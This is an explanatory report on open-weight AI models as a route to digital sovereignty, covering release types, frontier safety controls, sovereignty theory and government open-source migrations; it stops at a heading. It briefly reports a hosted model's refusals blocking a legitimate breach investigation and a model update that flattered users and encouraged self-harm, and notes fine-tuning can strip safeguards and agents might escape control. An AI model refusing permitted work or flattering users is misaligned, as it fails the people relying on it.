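# Open-weight models as a sovereignty strategy and the limits this sets on frontier safety controls

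## Open weights and the three kinds of frontier safety control

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, anyone can download. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model without an account at the company that built it. Many governments now treat such models as a way to gain digital sovereignty, roughly a state's ability to make and carry out its own decisions about the digital technology it depends on. The most capable general-purpose models, or frontier models, come almost entirely from companies in the United States and China. A ministry elsewhere that rents access to one depends on a foreign firm and on the laws of that firm's home country. A downloaded copy removes much of that dependence, but it also removes the company's ability to control the model and monitor its use, which safety measures for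 frontier models have mostly relied on.

### Weights, inference and fine-tuning

Modern AI models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units with connections between them. Each weight is a number that sets the strength of one connection. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights in response to the model's mistakes over billions or trillions of examples, so the weights store what the model has learned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. Once the system has been trained, copying the file that contains its weights costs almost nothing.

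Inference is the use of a model after training. In a language model, the tokenizer splits the user's text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the hardware passes them through the model's layers to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The weights stay the same throughout. Weights cannot be used on their own, so *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) counts a model as open-weight only if the release also includes the tokenizer, a full description of the architecture and enough code to compute those probabilities for any input.

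The hardware is the harder part. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, an open-weight model from a Chinese company, has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly all of them weights. It uses only 104 billion of them to produce each token, but these change from token to token, so all of them have to be available. At four bits each, the parameters would take up 1.4 terabytes. The published files keep some parts in a more precise format and total about 1.56 terabytes, according to *I researched the practical GPU specs for Kimi-K3*, a user's post on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Another post there, *Serve Kimi-K3 on your own GPUs*, estimates that the weights barely fit on one top-end server with eight graphics processors (GPUs), which leaves no room for the working memory that long documents require. Practical use therefore requires several such servers. Smaller models need less hardware but are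 less capable. In Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the best model that runs on a single server scores ten points below the top of a common capability index, and the best that runs on a single GPU scores 23 points below.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data to change what it does. It alters the weights and costs a small fraction of what the original training did. A health service might fine-tune a model on medical notes, or a university might fine-tune one on a minority language. Developers also use fine-tuning to add safeguards, the measures that stop a model from giving harmful help, and people who have the weights can use it to remove those safeguards.

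### What a user can see, change and keep

Developers can release a model in many ways between full secrecy and full disclosure, of which Bengio and colleagues list seven. For a state choosing what to depend on, the most important differences are between hosted, open-weight and fully open models. A hosted model stays on its provider's servers. The developer of a fully open model publishes the weights, the training code and enough about the data for others to study or rebuild the model.

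| | Hosted model | Open-weight model | Fully open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user can see | Inputs and outputs | The weights and every step of inference | The same, plus how training worked and on what data |
| The user can change | The instructions, and sometimes the weights through a fine-tuning service that the provider runs | The weights, without asking anyone | The weights and the training recipe |
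| The user can keep | Past answers | A working copy | A working copy and the means to train a new one |

People often call all downloadable models "open source", which overstates what most developers publish. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition, asks developers to describe their training data. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the description it asks for. The definition is itself disputed because, as *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) explains, it accepts "sufficiently detailed data information" in place of the data itself. Kimi K3 falls well short of the definition. NVIDIA, which offers the model on its own platform, lists the size of the training data and the method of collection as undisclosed. A government running Kimi K3 could inspect all 2.8 trillion weights and still not know what Moonshot had trained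 the model on.

Some models are fully open. Mozilla points to Switzerland, where a public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, gives the OLMo models of the American research institute Ai2 as another example, and places NVIDIA's Nemotron models between fully open and open-weight models because NVIDIA publishes much but not all of their training data. The ability to rebuild a model is of limited use to a state without the money or computers to do so, but any state gains something from being able to check what went into it.

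### One request by two routes

Suppose that an official in a health ministry pastes a confidential report on drug shortages into a model and asks for a summary.

If the model is hosted, the official signs in, so the provider knows which customer is asking. The report goes to the provider's servers, often in another country, where the provider can log it. A filter may scan the text and block it before inference begins. The model may refuse because the provider has trained it to, and a second filter may check the answer before it is sent back. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists other things a host can do: limit the number of requests, look for suspicious patterns, investigate abuse, update the safeguards, revoke one customer's access or discontinue the model for everybody. The ministry has no technical means of preventing any of this.

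Providers use these powers for more than stopping criminals. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, and outside evaluation found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) uses this episode to show what control over a hosted model makes possible. Refusals can also block legitimate work. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) reports that Hugging Face, while investigating a break-in to its own systems in July 2026, first turned to Anthropic's hosted Claude models. Their safeguards blocked much of the analysis because studying an attack looks much like preparing one. The investigators switched to an open-weight model and got useful results.

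Now suppose the ministry has downloaded a model and runs it on its own machines. The report never leaves the building. Only the ministry's own technicians can log the request, and filters operate only if the ministry installs them. The refusals the developer trained into the weights remain at first, but the ministry can fine-tune them away. If the developer publishes a corrected version, it has no effect until the ministry installs it. Nobody abroad can end the service by closing an account, although broken chips and a shortage of replacements could still end it.

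Many users of open-weight models take this second route only partway, sending their requests to a company that has downloaded the weights and sells access to them. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such host, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day. A ministry that used Fireworks would again have a provider that could log its requests, refuse them or cut off its access. It would still be better off than a closed model's customer, because it could use the same weights through another host or run them on its own servers.

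Some legal obligations also remain after a model is downloaded. Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3 lets anyone run, copy, modify and redistribute the model, and it exempts purely internal use from its commercial conditions. But a business that sells access to the model needs a separate agreement with Moonshot once it and its affiliates take in more than 20 million dollars over twelve months. The ministry would not need such an agreement, but a national cloud company serving local businesses might. It is doubtful how far such terms bind users in practice. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's open-weight models had been used for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited.

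### Why release cannot be undone

A company can publish the weights of a hosted model at any time, but it cannot take them back afterwards. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call release "one-directional" and accept that a developer then loses sight of how people use the model. This admission is somewhat more credible because Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models, co-wrote the framework. Casper and colleagues compare the GPT-4o episode with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights and more than three million downloads a month. If a similar fault had been found in that model, OpenAI could have published a repaired version and asked people to switch.

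Websites such as Hugging Face can delete a model, and Bengio and colleagues regard that as a real barrier to casual misuse. But this does not remove copies on private disks or other sites, and people can modify those copies. For its investigation, Hugging Face used a version of Z.AI's GLM-5.2 that NVIDIA had compressed to make it run faster. The investigators needed nobody's approval. Toh and Jain stress that a developer evaluates one model before release, while the public may end up using any of its modified versions, which no one is required to test.

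### What each control needs

Governments and developers have three main kinds of control over frontier models, and open weights affect each of them differently.

Proliferation controls are rules that limit who can obtain dangerous capabilities, such as export licences for weights. They require a known holder whom an authority can order not to share the weights, and who has not already published them. Hosting a model meets this condition imperfectly. Bengio and colleagues found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers. Capabilities can also spread through distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one, which requires no transfer of the stronger model's weights. Publishing weights undermines the controls much more, because it leaves no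 list of holders to whom a rule could apply. Toh and Jain conclude that nobody should be able to download frontier weights, and that only vetted organisations should have access, with identity checks, logs and the possibility of revocation. Their scheme would preserve the host's powers, but a state without a frontier developer of its own would remain a customer whose access somebody else can revoke.

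Staged release means giving access to a model in steps, starting with a small trusted group, so that problems can come to light before everyone has it. The developer has to learn what the early users find and be able to stop or change course. The early users also need a period of exclusive access. If the early stage is meant to let defenders repair software before attackers have a tool for breaking it, they lose that head start once weights of similar ability are available elsewhere.

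Casper and colleagues treat staged release as a route to open weights, in which the developer watches for unexpected uses and adjusts the safeguards before publishing the weights, which cannot be undone. They also examine technical methods that fall between open and closed release, none of them ready for large models. A developer could keep some of the model's layers on its own server while users run the rest, but attackers can easily reconstruct small missing portions. Encryption could let users hold a model they cannot run without the developer's help, but in practice it works only for models with up to tens of millions of parameters, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the size of Kimi K3.

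Safety coordination covers agreements and joint work between states on testing, thresholds, incident reporting or limits for frontier models. It requires all relevant developers to take part. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can freely release a model that another would consider too dangerous to publish, after minimal evaluation. A defector that hosts its model also does damage, but other states can press it to change or withdraw the service, whereas an open-weight release is permanent. Coordination is still the control that open weights threaten least in principle. States can agree on tests that a developer must run before publishing anything, and public weights let every state's experts examine the same model. But open weights weaken the part of coordination that depends on monitoring models in use. A host can report attempts to misuse its model, while misuse of a private copy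 comes to light only if the user admits it or the harm becomes visible.

### A claim to test

The central tension between open weights as a sovereignty strategy and the control of frontier models is that outsiders cannot supervise a state they cannot cut off. The state's own government can still supervise use. If a health ministry runs a model on its own servers, its government can log, filter and punish, much as a commercial host would. Protection from disconnection also doesn't strictly require public weights. A private copy under contract would give the ministry a working model while the developer still knew who held it. Publishing the weights gives the same independence to everyone, including people whom no government is watching.

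How much this matters depends on how capable the models are, and most national models are far from the frontier. The open-weight models close to it come from companies in the producer states, the United States and China. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the capability lag, the time between a hosted model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. Raschka looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The true lag may be longer, since laboratories may have reached those scores earlier with models they kept private.

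A state that depends on foreign models gives others few new capabilities by publishing a much weaker model of its own, because anyone who wanted those capabilities could already download a better one. If sovereignty policy weakens frontier controls, the effect should appear mainly where governments adopt, pay for or protect near-frontier releases from American and Chinese companies.

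## What digital sovereignty means in the research literature

Governments, companies and activists all call for digital sovereignty, but they mean different things by it. A downloaded model meets some of their demands but not others, so the value of open weights to a state depends on which kind of sovereignty it wants.

### A political claim with competing uses

Sovereignty classically means supreme authority within a territory, free from outside interference. In the 1990s many writers expected the internet to weaken it, because networks crossed borders and technology changed faster than legislatures could act. Pohle and Thiel (2020), in *Digital sovereignty*, describe how the idea returned. A few large companies had come to own infrastructure that whole societies relied on. Then, in 2013, the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by the United States and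 its allies. Pohle and Thiel find the reaction slightly paradoxical, because governments demanded exclusive control over their own communications and data while few people questioned the concentration of power itself.

Some researchers conclude that digital sovereignty is now a "discursive practice" more than a legal concept, meaning that people use the term to argue for policies they want. Claims about the state's control over infrastructure and security often lead to data localisation, a requirement to store or process data inside the country. Economic claims concern domestic firms. In 2019, for example, France and Germany announced Gaia-X, a shared standard to help smaller European cloud providers compete with Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In democracies, and especially in Germany, politicians also speak of the sovereignty of individual users, which they hope to strengthen through encryption,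 data protection and digital education. *The European Strive for Digital Sovereignty* points out that the term's vagueness is part of its appeal, because politicians of every party can read their own priorities into it.

States, civil society groups and Indigenous peoples all use the word "sovereignty" about digital technology, but they mean different things by it, according to *What does the notion of "sovereignty" mean when referring to the digital?* (Couture and Toupin, 2019). Couture and Toupin began this literature review after a friend in the technology activist movement, who had spoken of autonomy for years, started to speak of sovereignty instead. A later conversation, *Sovereign AI, the fragmented internet, data crawlers, and the opacity of consent* (Couture, Toupin and Borbach, 2025), discusses how these meanings can contradict one another. An authoritarian state may claim sovereignty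 to monitor its citizens, while a civil society group uses the word for protection against that monitoring. Toupin adds that an updated review would have to cover "sovereign AI", but doubts how well the label fits. The Canadian telecoms company Telus, for instance, is building "sovereign AI factories" with the American chipmaker Nvidia.

A common criticism is that digital sovereignty is disguised protectionism. Pohle and Thiel report that the term has mainly negative connotations in the United States, where critics count a wide range of foreign privacy, localisation and content rules as potential trade barriers. Definitions proposed in Europe and Canada are narrower and allow restrictions that protect privacy or culture. Other critics see digital sovereignty as a tool of state control. *Criminal liability for spreading fake news*, a study of Jordanian law, contrasts the European Union, which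 uses the idea to protect citizens' data and hold large platforms to account, with Jordan, where the state uses a 2023 law to assert control over the national information space and protect the regime.

Both criticisms have some force. Pohle and Thiel note that supporters of data localisation often have unstated motives, such as easier police access to data or revenue for local internet providers. They also warn that building digital sovereignty can mean building infrastructure for control and manipulation. But a government that wants independence for bad reasons may still be dependent. Both criticisms concern what a state would do with more control, so they don't settle whether foreigners can exploit its dependence.

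### Authority, capacity and freedom from coercion

In this debate, "digital sovereignty" can mean three different things. One is legal authority, the right to make binding rules. *Digital sovereignty and artificial intelligence* (2024) argues for defining sovereignty similarly, as legitimate control, because a definition based on control alone gives no way to ask whether those who exercise control have any right to do so.

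A 2020 European Parliament strategy paper, quoted in *The Brussels Effect, European Regulatory Power and Political Capital*, treated digital sovereignty as practical capacity, defining it as "Europe's ability to act independently in the digital world". Capacity need not mean self-sufficiency. *Beyond sovereignty as authority*, which examines European policy on platforms and semiconductors, concludes that the European project does not aim to do without foreign technology altogether.

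Freedom from coercion means that no outsider can force a state to act by threatening to withdraw something it needs, or gain an advantage by watching what it does. A state can have great authority or capacity and still lack this freedom.

The contact-tracing apps of the COVID-19 pandemic show that a state can have legal authority over a technology without the capacity to build it or control over whether it stays available. The British government had the legal right to run a centralised app of its own design. In June 2020 it abandoned that app because it could not make it work without the interface that Apple and Google provided, and it switched to their decentralised system. An Apple executive had meanwhile told a European audience that the two companies could disable the system region by region once it was no longer needed.

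### How networks become tools of coercion

The leading account of this kind of exposure, from political science, is *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019). It explains how states can use networks that businesses built for efficiency as weapons. A bank gains most from a payment network that other banks already use, so the largest network tends to attract the most new members. Over time, a few hubs handle most of the traffic, and a member loses a lot by leaving unless many others leave too. The businesses that build these hubs usually have no political aim, but every hub falls under some government's jurisdiction, most often that of the United States or another advanced economy.

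That government can gather information from whatever passes through the hub, which is called the panopticon effect after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people could observe everyone else. It can also cut others off from the hub or penalise them for using it, which is called the chokepoint effect.

Besides jurisdiction over a hub, a government needs laws and agencies that can make it comply. Farrell and Newman illustrate this with two cases. SWIFT, a cooperative based in Belgium, carries payment instructions between banks, and by 2016 it served about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. The United States and its European allies could use it both to monitor others and to exclude them, provided that the allies agreed with each other. On the internet, the United States collected enormous amounts of data through its technology companies, despite its allies' objections.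 It did not create chokepoints there, partly because it had no institutions for ordering those companies to cut other countries off, and partly because several administrations thought an open network served American interests better.

Once a stronger state has cut off a weaker one, Farrell and Newman expect the weaker state to withdraw from the network, try to turn the network against the stronger state, or help build an alternative. They do not predict which it will choose, but say the choice will depend on its own institutions and its position in the network. They expect states to stay as long as the benefits exceed the costs, and think the most serious threat to American network power would be the defection of allies, who control important hubs or could credibly build their own.

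There is less evidence for these reactions than for the coercion. When the United States barred the Chinese telecoms firm ZTE from its suppliers, the Chinese government appears to have reconsidered its reliance on foreign chips. After Western threats to exclude Russia from SWIFT, President Putin said that more and more countries were setting up alternative payment systems. Both examples show that states want to escape their dependence after a cut-off or a threat of one, but not that they succeed. Farrell and Newman fairly describe their case studies as a "plausibility probe".

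FEPS's *Digital sovereignty and a new multilateralism for the AI era* (2026), a brief from a European progressive think tank, applies Farrell and Newman's theory of weaponized interdependence to AI chips, cloud computing and data networks. The theory holds that states with legal authority over a network's hubs can use them to spy on others or cut them off. It fits hosted models well, because hosts can log and refuse requests, and the leading providers are subject to American law. Open weights remove this hub, since any number of hosts can run the same file. Farrell and Newman exempt markets such as oil, where supply is too diversified for a single point of control. A published model comes close to that condition, but the supply of new models does not, because few companies can make one near the frontier. If the theory is right, cut-offs should increase demand for open weights, but it gives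 no reason to expect supply to keep up.

### From digital sovereignty to "AI agency"

In June 2026 Stanford University and the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, held a workshop on why countries want their own AI. The resulting memo, Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, suggests understanding AI sovereignty as "AI agency", a country's ability to carry out choices in line with its national interests. On this reading, few governments seek self-sufficiency. They are more likely to seek guaranteed access to foreign models and hardware, with some domestic capacity, including modified foreign open models, as a backup.

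Countries may also try to deter a cut-off. A country with critical minerals, cheap energy for data centres, valuable data or a large market can threaten to withhold access to them in return. Stanford FSI cautions that such leverage may work only once, because a supplier that has been pressured this way will look for other partners.

"AI agency" is a more realistic aim than independence, but it is loosely defined. A government that rents a hosted model could claim to have agency simply because it chose to rent. The term is more useful if it also requires the government to have another option in case the provider withdraws. Open weights can supply that option for the many tasks that do not need a frontier model.

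Stanford FSI also found that large cross-border dangers, such as cyberattacks, biological threats and AI agents that escape control, have not been central to debates about sovereignty. After the United States blocked access to Anthropic's Fable model in 2026, the foreign reaction focused much more on the American "kill switch" than on what the model could do. The memo summarises research and a discussion among experts, with American strategy in view, and does not count or code government documents. It is therefore reasonable evidence of how specialists see the debate, but weaker evidence of any particular government's views.

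### Sovereignty as a product

Companies now sell sovereignty directly to governments. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026), a brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), uses public documents to survey what five large American companies were offering: Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and OpenAI. It counts only initiatives with an explicit sovereignty label or one of a few programme names. For example, an Nvidia data centre qualified only if Nvidia or an official partner called it an "AI factory". The brief also covers a selection of smaller companies around the world.

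By June 2026 they had found Nvidia AI factories, built or under way, in 25 countries, and 18 initiatives in OpenAI's programme for governments. About half of the OpenAI initiatives involved its Stargate data-centre project, and six were purely educational. The cloud companies offer different degrees of separation from their global networks. In the mildest version, the American company runs the cloud but lets the customer keep the encryption keys. In another, a local firm operates the American technology, as the Thales subsidiary S3NS does in France with Google's. The strictest version is disconnected from the company's global cloud and sometimes from the internet. Its buyers are mostly defence and security bodies.

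Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that sovereign AI products often change the form of a country's dependence without ending it. A country that buys an AI factory can keep its data at home, but switching to another chipmaker later would mean rewriting a lot of code. OpenAI's partners can host its models locally but cannot inspect or modify the underlying systems. Microsoft and AWS have promised to contest in court any order to suspend their European services, which Meinhardt and colleagues take as an admission that American law still applies to those services. Smaller companies usually depend on foreign chips, cloud services or models too. Sovereign Australia AI, for example, uses Nvidia's chips. Meinhardt and colleagues recommend open-weight and fully open models to reduce dependence on a model's developer, but note that customers would typically still need proprietary hardware and cloud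 services to run them at scale.

The counts show how widely companies sell under the sovereignty label, but not how much control any buyer gained, since the survey relied on announcements and measured no outcomes such as the cost of switching. All five large companies are American, so there is no comparison with the big Chinese suppliers. HAI has received money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and AWS, and James Landay, who co-wrote the brief, is a consultant to Google. The main finding contradicts those companies' marketing, so their money probably did not shape it. The advice that governments will have to accept some dependence on American providers suits the donors better, though it may also be true.

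### A formal index of AI sovereignty

Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, treat sovereignty as a matter of degree and try to calculate how much of it a government should buy. Both work for the consultancy Accenture but wrote in a personal capacity. In their model, a government divides a fixed budget among four pillars: data (D), computing infrastructure (C), control over models (M) and norms (N), which means fitting AI to local languages and values. Each pillar gets a score between 0 and 1. For data, compute and norms, the score is

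1 − e^(−ax)

where x is the money spent on that pillar and a is the country's skill at turning money into capacity. The first sums spent achieve the most. Control over models follows the same curve, with a bonus for having data and compute together:

M = 1 − e^(−ax) + θDC, up to a maximum of 1

Here θ sets the size of the bonus. The sovereignty index S is a weighted sum of the four scores:

S = w₁D + w₂C + w₃M + w₄N

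The weights add up to 1 and express the government's priorities.

Suppose a government has four units of money to spend, every pillar has a weight of 0.25, a = 1 throughout, and θ = 0.3. Spending one unit on each pillar gives data, compute and norms a score of 0.63 each. Models score 0.63 + 0.3 × 0.63 × 0.63, or about 0.75, and the index comes to 0.66. If the government spends all four units on models instead, their score rises to 0.98 but the other pillars score zero and the index falls to about 0.25, so a national model without the data and computers to support it scores badly.

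Singh and Sengupta's first rule is to divide the budget so that an extra unit of money produces the same gain in every pillar. When the budget is split equally, extra money for data or compute raises the index at a rate of 0.109 per unit, compared with 0.092 for models or norms, so under this rule the government should move some money from models and norms to data and compute.

The second choice is openness, O, which runs from 0 for isolation to 1 for full integration with the rest of the world. The government chooses its spending and its openness to maximise

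W = αS + (1 − α)g ln(1 + kO) − λpO

The middle term is the benefit of openness, which levels off as O rises, and g and k set its size and shape. The last term is the cost of exposure to foreigners, where p is the cost per unit of openness and λ is the government's sensitivity to risk. A higher α means that the government cares more about sovereignty and less about the benefits of openness. The best level of openness is the point where a little more would add as much cost as benefit:

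O* = (1 − α)g / (λp) − 1/k

The government chooses 0 if the result is below 0, and 1 if it is above 1. With α = 0.6, g = 1, k = 4, p = 0.5 and λ = 1, the best level is 0.4/0.5 − 0.25 = 0.55. If a cut-off then doubles the government's sensitivity to risk, λ becomes 2 and the best level drops to 0.15.

That second result makes the model hard to apply to open weights, because Singh and Sengupta's openness variable combines open models, foreign cloud services and cross-border programming interfaces. A government that followed the formula after a cut-off would cut back on all three, even though downloaded weights would protect it from the next cut-off. Giving weights their own variable would help. If the exposure cost for weights were half as high (p = 0.25), their best level after the cut-off would still be 0.55.

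The index also leaves out harm to other states, because the exposure term counts only what the government itself stands to lose. Suppose openness means publishing a capable model's weights, and each unit of it causes 0.3 units of expected harm abroad. The government would still choose 0.55, but a planner who added that harm to the cost would choose 0.4/0.8 − 0.25 = 0.25. The index also omits benefits abroad, which would raise the planner's choice. Whether a state publishes too much or too little therefore depends on how these harms and benefits compare, which the model cannot show.

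Singh and Sengupta's main conclusion is that most countries should settle between isolation and full openness, but this follows largely from the curves they assumed, since they did not fit the model to data. For India, they combine an α of 0.7 with 1987 estimates of what it costs the economy to raise a rupee of public money, and derive a threshold of 2.2 to 3.1 that a programme's return must clear. But the index has no price in rupees, so a ministry could not tell whether a programme had cleared the threshold. Their advice to match spending on data with spending on computers does not depend on that threshold and is more useful.

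### A test for possession of weights

The Weizenbaum Institute's *Digital Sovereignty* suggests making any claim to digital sovereignty more precise by asking who is to become sovereign, and over what. For open weights, it also helps to ask which sense of sovereignty is meant.

| Meaning | Question to ask | What possession of weights adds | What it does not add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom from coercion | Can an outsider watch or stop the state's use of the model? | Requests can stay at home, and nobody can withdraw the copy | Secure supplies of chips and of newer models |
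| Practical capacity | Can the state run, adapt and replace the model? | The state can run and fine-tune it | Hardware, skilled staff and the means to train a successor |
| Legal authority | Can the state make rules for the model's use and enforce them? | A host within reach of its courts, if it runs the model at home | Power over the foreign developer or over private copies |

Of the aims of digital sovereignty, possessing a model's weights best serves freedom from coercion, but it secures only the model itself. According to Meinhardt and colleagues, American export controls on Nvidia chips badly delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer. Downloading a model could not have solved that problem. Possessing the weights adds to a state's practical capacity only if the state already has computers and people who can use them.

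A government's legal authority gains the least from open weights, and public release can even weaken it, because a government has less control over a resident with a private copy than over a company that hosts the model on its territory. The private copy also gives the resident digital sovereignty in the individual sense that Pohle and Thiel describe, including independence from the resident's own government.

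## What earlier state open-source software programmes achieved

Governments tried to reduce their dependence on foreign technology companies long before anyone could download a capable AI model. From about 2000, several of them began replacing Microsoft products with open-source software, whose source code anyone may read, change and pass on. They usually replaced Windows with Linux, and Microsoft Office with LibreOffice or its predecessor, OpenOffice. Some of these programmes have lasted twenty years and others collapsed. Since they used much the same software, the difference must be mostly due to other factors.

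### Munich's LiMux

In 2003 Munich decided to move most of its computers to LiMux, its own version of Linux. A European Commission case study shows that the city knew early on that it would have to redevelop many of its applications. By 2013 about 15,000 of its 18,000 workstations ran LiMux, according to Channel Futures' *Munich Ditches Linux. Here's Why Open Source Fans Shouldn't Worry*. Linux Today's *City of Munich Is Ditching Linux and Moves Back to Windows* reports that the city saved more than €10 million on licences.

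In 2017 the council voted to return to Windows. Silicon UK reported a cost of €49.3 million for 29,000 Windows 10 desktops, as part of an €89 million overhaul of the city's IT. The overhaul included €29.9 million for software licences and €24 million for consultants.

People still disagree about why Munich returned to Windows. CIO Dive reported that supporters of the return said running two operating systems caused incompatibilities, because a minority of machines had stayed on Windows. Karl-Heinz Schneider, who had led LiMux, saw no compelling technical reason for the change and called it political, according to *Munich Is Ditching Linux For Purely Political Reasons*, a post on the pro-Linux blog It's FOSS. Linux Magazine's *Munich Plans to Ditch Linux and Go Back to Windows* points to the election of a mayor friendlier to Microsoft and to Microsoft's opening of a new headquarters in Munich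 in 2016. It adds that Accenture, the consultancy that found many departments struggling with Linux, was a Microsoft partner.

The timing fits the political explanation but doesn't prove it. Accenture's advice is a better clue. Neowin's *Munich authorities considering a return to Windows after a decade on Linux* reports that the consultancy told the city to move towards applications that run on any system, such as web apps, which would have eased the incompatibilities without a full return to Windows. Linux worked well enough to run most of a large city's computers for years, but it had real problems, and after the change of mayor there was no majority for solving them while staying on Linux.

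### The French Gendarmerie

The Gendarmerie, a French military police force, went further with its move to open-source software and did not reverse it. A small group of its IT experts began planning in 2001, and the force started moving workstations to Ubuntu, a version of Linux, in 2008. The group wanted a system that did not depend on third parties, according to a European Commission case study (2012). The network was awkward to convert because its 95,000 users were spread across 4,300 local networks, each with a slow link to the centre (Dumond, 2013, *Linux on desktop*).

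The best available figures on the programme come from General Marc Boget, whose agency runs IT for the police and the Gendarmerie. In May 2026 he testified under oath to a parliamentary inquiry that only 1,054 of 80,000 PCs (1.3%) still ran Windows, and that none of the servers did (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 39*, 2026).

Estimates of the savings differ widely. Boget put the spending avoided since 2004 at €534 million, about €24 million a year. An officer quoted by Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, said the switch from Windows and Microsoft Office saved €2 million a year. Boget's total also covers work phones, and any figure for avoided spending depends on what the force would otherwise have bought. The Gendarmerie probably did save money, but the larger figure is too uncertain to use for budgeting.

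Boget gave much of the credit to staffing. The Gendarmerie has recruited its own IT specialists since 1987, and their careers alternate between technical posts and police work. Boget said an engineer would not join to do the same job as in the private sector for less pay. The agency hires French contractors, but its own staff direct them, and its tenders require open standards and the ability to change supplier.

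The French tax authority shows that an organisation with such staff can still move slowly. It employs 5,000 IT specialists and has used LibreOffice throughout since 2015, at almost no cost, compared with about €10 million a year for a commercial suite. Yet its workstations, about 110,000 of them, still run Windows. Tomasz Blanc, its head of IT, told the same inquiry that until recently some of its tools worked only on Windows. The authority is now studying whether it could send out security fixes and install programs remotely on Linux as efficiently as it does on Windows. Blanc estimates that changing a whole system takes about a decade. In April 2026, according to Tech Newsday's *France orders full shift from Windows to Linux across government workstations*, France announced a government-wide move on the Gendarmerie's model. Blanc's account suggests that this will take far longer than the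 announcement implies.

### Schleswig-Holstein

The most ambitious current migration is in the German state of Schleswig-Holstein and covers 60,000 computers, according to Niemeyer (2026) in *Was wir gerade machen, ist einzigartig*. The state wants to replace Microsoft's office, e-mail, collaboration and directory software, and eventually Windows. It finished moving more than 40,000 mailboxes in October 2025, according to *Schleswig-Holstein Advances Open-Source Migration Across State IT*, The Drop Times' summary of government announcements. By December almost 80% of workplaces outside the tax administration used LibreOffice.

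The remaining 20% or so still need Word or Excel because specialised applications depend on them, according to heise online's *Goodbye, Microsoft*. The state reports saving more than €15 million a year in licence fees, against a one-off investment of €9 million in 2026. At that rate the savings cover the investment in about seven months, not counting the time staff spend learning new programs or working around missing functions, which may be considerable. A study of the Swiss public sector, reported in Netzwoche's *So aufwändig wird die Microsoft-365-Ablösung für Schweizer Verwaltungen* (2026), found that leaving Microsoft 365 would mean high costs, extra work for staff and lost functions.

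Users in Schleswig-Holstein have mixed views of the switch to open-source software. In an October 2026 study, 49% of state employees rated it positively (ntv, *49 Prozent sehen Open Source in Landesverwaltung positiv*, 2026). In September, a judges' association surveyed more than 300 judges about their electronic case files and the new software. *Ergebnisse zur Umfrage der NRV SH zur E-Akte und den Open-Source-Produkten* (Künssler-McIlwain, 2026) reports that the judges described many weaknesses in the case-file system and that the association wants outside consultants to improve the system's performance. People with complaints are more likely to answer such a survey, and open-source software may not be the cause of slow case files. But the state has also hurried the switch, and heise online's *Open source migration* reports that the data protection commissioner, who shares the worry about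 Microsoft's monopoly, advised a slower pace and more coordination with other states.

Replacing Windows will take longer. Neowin's *25,000 German state computers will bid goodbye to Windows* reported that the state originally planned to move to Linux by the end of 2026, starting with about 25,000 computers that were to get LibreOffice first. In September 2026, heise online (2026) reported that the State Chancellery had moved just over 200 employees to Linux, so the state will almost certainly miss its deadline.

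### Brazil and China

Brazil's federal government began to favour free software in 2003, under President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, to reduce licence payments abroad and build up a domestic industry. It set up a committee to coordinate the change and later a portal where agencies could share programs, but each ministry adopted free software at its own pace. A related scheme gave tax breaks for cheap home computers that came with Linux, but many buyers reportedly replaced Linux with unlicensed copies of Windows. After President Dilma Rousseff's removal in 2016, the next government went back to buying Microsoft products on a large scale. The policy produced some useful shared software, but it depended on the support of individual presidents.

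China's first national operating system, Red Flag Linux, did worse, even though the same party stayed in power. The Chinese Academy of Sciences began developing it in 1999 as an alternative to Windows, but it struggled to compete with cheap pirated copies. The company that sold it closed in 2014 amid a dispute over funding and unpaid wages, and new owners later revived the name.

Its successors, chiefly Kylin and UnionTech's UOS, have had much more help from procurement rules. In 2014 China barred Windows 8 from central government purchases, and since late 2023 its list of operating systems approved for government purchase has included only Chinese ones, most of them built on Linux. China also has far more people able to maintain such systems than it did in 1999. The Tony Blair Institute's *Open Source* (2026) describes China's community of open-source developers as one of the world's largest.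 However, excluding foreign competitors guarantees sales, so these systems' market share shows little about whether officials would choose them over foreign alternatives.

### openDesk and the Sovereign Tech Agency

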